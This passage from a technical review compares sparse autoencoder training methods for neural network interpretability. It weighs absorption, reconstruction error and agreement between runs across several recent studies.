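|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
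| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

Matryoshka training reduces absorption the most but slightly worsens reconstruction. C²R does not worsen reconstruction, but the margins of error for its absorption score and OrtSAE's overlap. Both C²R and OrtSAE penalise high cosines, so their low cosines are not independent evidence for either method. Splitting was already rare in this task. C²R reduced the average number of latents per letter from 1.10 to 1.04, or one or two fewer latents across the whole alphabet.

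The "consistency" in C²R's name refers to using the same latent for a concept on different inputs. Jin and colleagues use the five runs to give margins of error for the scores, but do not compare the five dictionaries with one another.

A penalty on similar decoder vectors could make a dictionary represent weekdays on a circle less accurately. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 in the network, so a dictionary with the seven correct directions would incur the penalty for each day. Training could reduce the penalty by merging Monday with Tuesday, or by pushing their decoder vectors further apart than the network's own directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

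### Objectives meant to make runs agree

Wang and colleagues extend the Matryoshka idea by making every latent its own group. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from the first latent, the first two, and so on, which should order the latents from the most common feature to the least. They state that only the true dictionary reaches the lowest loss if its spark (the smallest number of linearly dependent directions) is large enough and the features can be ranked by frequency. The seven weekdays don't meet the spark condition when their directions lie in a plane, and their similar frequencies make the ranking uncertain.

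The proof also depends on the claim that any dictionary with the lowest nested loss has the lowest full reconstruction error as well. This is false when features occur together. Suppose the true features are at right angles and have positive strengths, and the first latent's decoder vector is tilted by a small angle ε towards the last feature. If these two features sometimes occur together, the error of every partial reconstruction falls in proportion to ε, while the error of the full reconstruction rises only in proportion to ε². A small tilt therefore lowers the nested loss, so the true dictionary does not minimize it, which is another instance of the hedging problem.

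On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered autoencoders placed matching latents in more similar positions from run to run than Matryoshka autoencoders did. But their decoder vectors were less similar across runs overall. They were more similar only among the early latents, up to a cutoff somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. The ordered autoencoders also had slightly worse reconstruction.

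Archetypal autoencoders require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, which excludes directions far from any data. Latents could still rotate around a circle centred on the origin, because averages of points on such a circle can point in any direction in its plane. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also question the reported stability of archetypal autoencoders, which they attribute to runs that started from the same k-means clustering of the data. They propose a competing method, so an independent check would be useful, but two runs with the same starting point are clearly a poor test of whether the seed matters.

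Their own method links each latent's encoder vector wᵢ to its decoder vector by requiring

wᵢ·dᵢ = 1

When the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is constrained to equal 1, adding the decoder vector to the activation vector raises the latent's pre-activation by exactly 1. In ordinary autoencoders, this dot product is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others, and those near 0 tend to be harder to interpret. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint removes freedom because the encoder can no longer vary independently of the decoder.

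Aligned training reportedly improves reconstruction, leaves almost no dead latents (latents that are never active) and makes separate runs agree more closely. The improvement in agreement is shown as a curve, without a summary number, and part of it may come from having fewer dead latents, since these learn little that another run could reproduce. The constraint still allows more than one dictionary. Rotating all encoder and decoder vectors around a circle by the same angle doesn't change the inner products between them. A dictionary in which "labrador" absorbs "dog" also satisfies the constraint exactly, so aligned training does not rule out absorption.

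Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK autoencoder, based on the obstacles they identified in theory. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative as well as positive. The second is a penalty on overlap between the decoder vectors of latents that are active, or nearly active, on the same input. The third is a multi-step encoder that refines the activations five times instead of computing them in one step.

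The table gives their results for Pythia-160M. The last column is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching latents one-to-one between the runs.

| Autoencoder | Squared error | Decoder cosine between runs | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
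| The same with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each input activates 40 latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means two TopK runs typically share about 23 of them. AbsTopK raises this to about 31 but reconstructs worse. The multi-step encoder gives the best reconstruction and the lowest agreement. No version improves on TopK in both reconstruction and agreement, and this also holds for the vision encoder DINOv2.

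On synthetic data, by contrast, the version with all three changes recovered the dictionary almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.999 between runs, compared with 0.606 for TopK. But the synthetic features could have positive or negative strengths, and an ordinary TopK latent can represent only one sign, so TopK would have needed twice as many latents to do equally well.

If a sparse autoencoder allows negative activations, two mutually exclusive classes with opposite directions, such as the antipodal pairs in small networks, can share a latent, with positive activations for one class and negative activations for the other. The sign distinguishes the classes, so an analysis that records only whether the latent is active would wrongly treat them as merged.

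*Beyond SAEs* finds a clearer benefit from better encoding. Its method, ConSDL, optimises the activations separately for each input instead of using an encoder. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6 per cent higher for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent higher for activations than the average of six ordinary methods. That average includes weak methods, so the percentages don't show the advantage over the best one. Together with the results of Nelson and colleagues, these results suggest that how a more powerful encoder is trained matters as much as its power.

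### Latents tied to given classes

In all these methods, the training process determines the classes. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies the classes as labels during training. It uses CLIP's representations of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

Besides its encoder and decoder, ClasSAE learns an affinity matrix M. Its entry Mᵢ꜀ is close to 1 if latent i "claims" class c and close to 0 otherwise. The total number of claims is limited to an average of 40 per latent, but a specialised latent can claim one class and a general latent many. For each image, the score of class c is

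s꜀ = (1/k) Σ pᵢMᵢ꜀

where pᵢ is close to 1 if latent i is among the k latents selected for the image. The score is therefore the share of selected latents that claim the class. Training adds a term to the reconstruction loss that rewards a high score for the correct class compared with the other classes. This term changes both the claims and the encoder, so latents that fit the label become more likely to be selected.

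The labels make the reconstruction less accurate. The main version explained 93.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 97.3 per cent for BatchTopK. But its affinity matrix agreed more closely with the associations between latents and classes measured on new images. The average cosine was 0.82, compared with 0.41 for BatchTopK, whose matrix was calculated after training.

ClasSAE spreads the information about a class over many latents rather than giving each class its own, but it shares those latents less between classes than BatchTopK does. Stępień and colleagues removed the latents most relevant to a class and measured how much more this harmed recognition of that class than of others. With 20 latents removed, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and BatchTopK 0.45, but with 600 removed, ClasSAE scored 0.51 and BatchTopK 0.05.

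ClasSAE's training objective rewards separate latents for the classes, so finding them is not evidence that the network itself separates the classes. In a control experiment that limits this objection, Stępień and colleagues shuffled the labels, and the agreement on new images fell from 0.82 to 0.02. ClasSAE therefore cannot create classes from labels unrelated to the images, and its success with the real labels shows that CLIP's representations contain information about the real classes.

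But shuffling the labels does not test whether the network uses those classes as units. For example, a network might represent the seven days of the week separately, while someone labels Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday as one class and the other three days as another. An autoencoder could learn latents for the two groups that would identify them perfectly in new text, even if the network does not use this grouping. A stricter control would sort the 1,000 ImageNet classes into random groups.

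An autoencoder trained without labels provides better evidence about the network than one trained with them. The researchers matched the latents of the study's standard ReLU autoencoder to classes only after training, and it identified the correct class for 76 per cent of images. The main version of ClasSAE scored 75 per cent, and its other two versions scored 79 and 80 per cent. Much of the class structure was therefore available without supervision, though not necessarily as one direction per class.

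### Agreement on a wrong dictionary

Agreement between runs alone can't show that a dictionary is correct. If every run used the same fixed set of random decoder vectors, the dictionaries would agree perfectly but contain no information about the network. Absorption is a more realistic example because the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss. Better training would therefore find it from more seeds, and its latents for labradors and for all other dogs would count as stable. The five BatchTopK runs by Jin and colleagues had similar absorption scores, although the same words may not have been affected.

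With synthetic data, researchers can compare each learned dictionary directly with the true one. Wang and colleagues did this with 100 features, five active at a time, in 80 dimensions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true features after one-to-one matching.

| Autoencoder | Between two runs | Between a run and the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
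| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordinary TopK dictionaries resemble each other more than they resemble the true one. Unrelated mistakes in each run would not easily explain this, so some of the wrong directions must recur. Matryoshka training slightly reduced the agreement between runs but slightly improved the match with the true dictionary, so choosing between these two methods by agreement alone would favour the less accurate one.

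The ordered autoencoder did best on both measures. In a second synthetic experiment with a different design, however, it was about as consistent as the other types and had a higher reconstruction error.

A language model's true dictionary is unknown, but some classes are easy to check. For example, a researcher can find all the tokens that name Monday and count how often the Monday latent is inactive on them, across several seeds and dictionary sizes. If it is inactive on the same Monday tokens in every run, all the runs share the same error.
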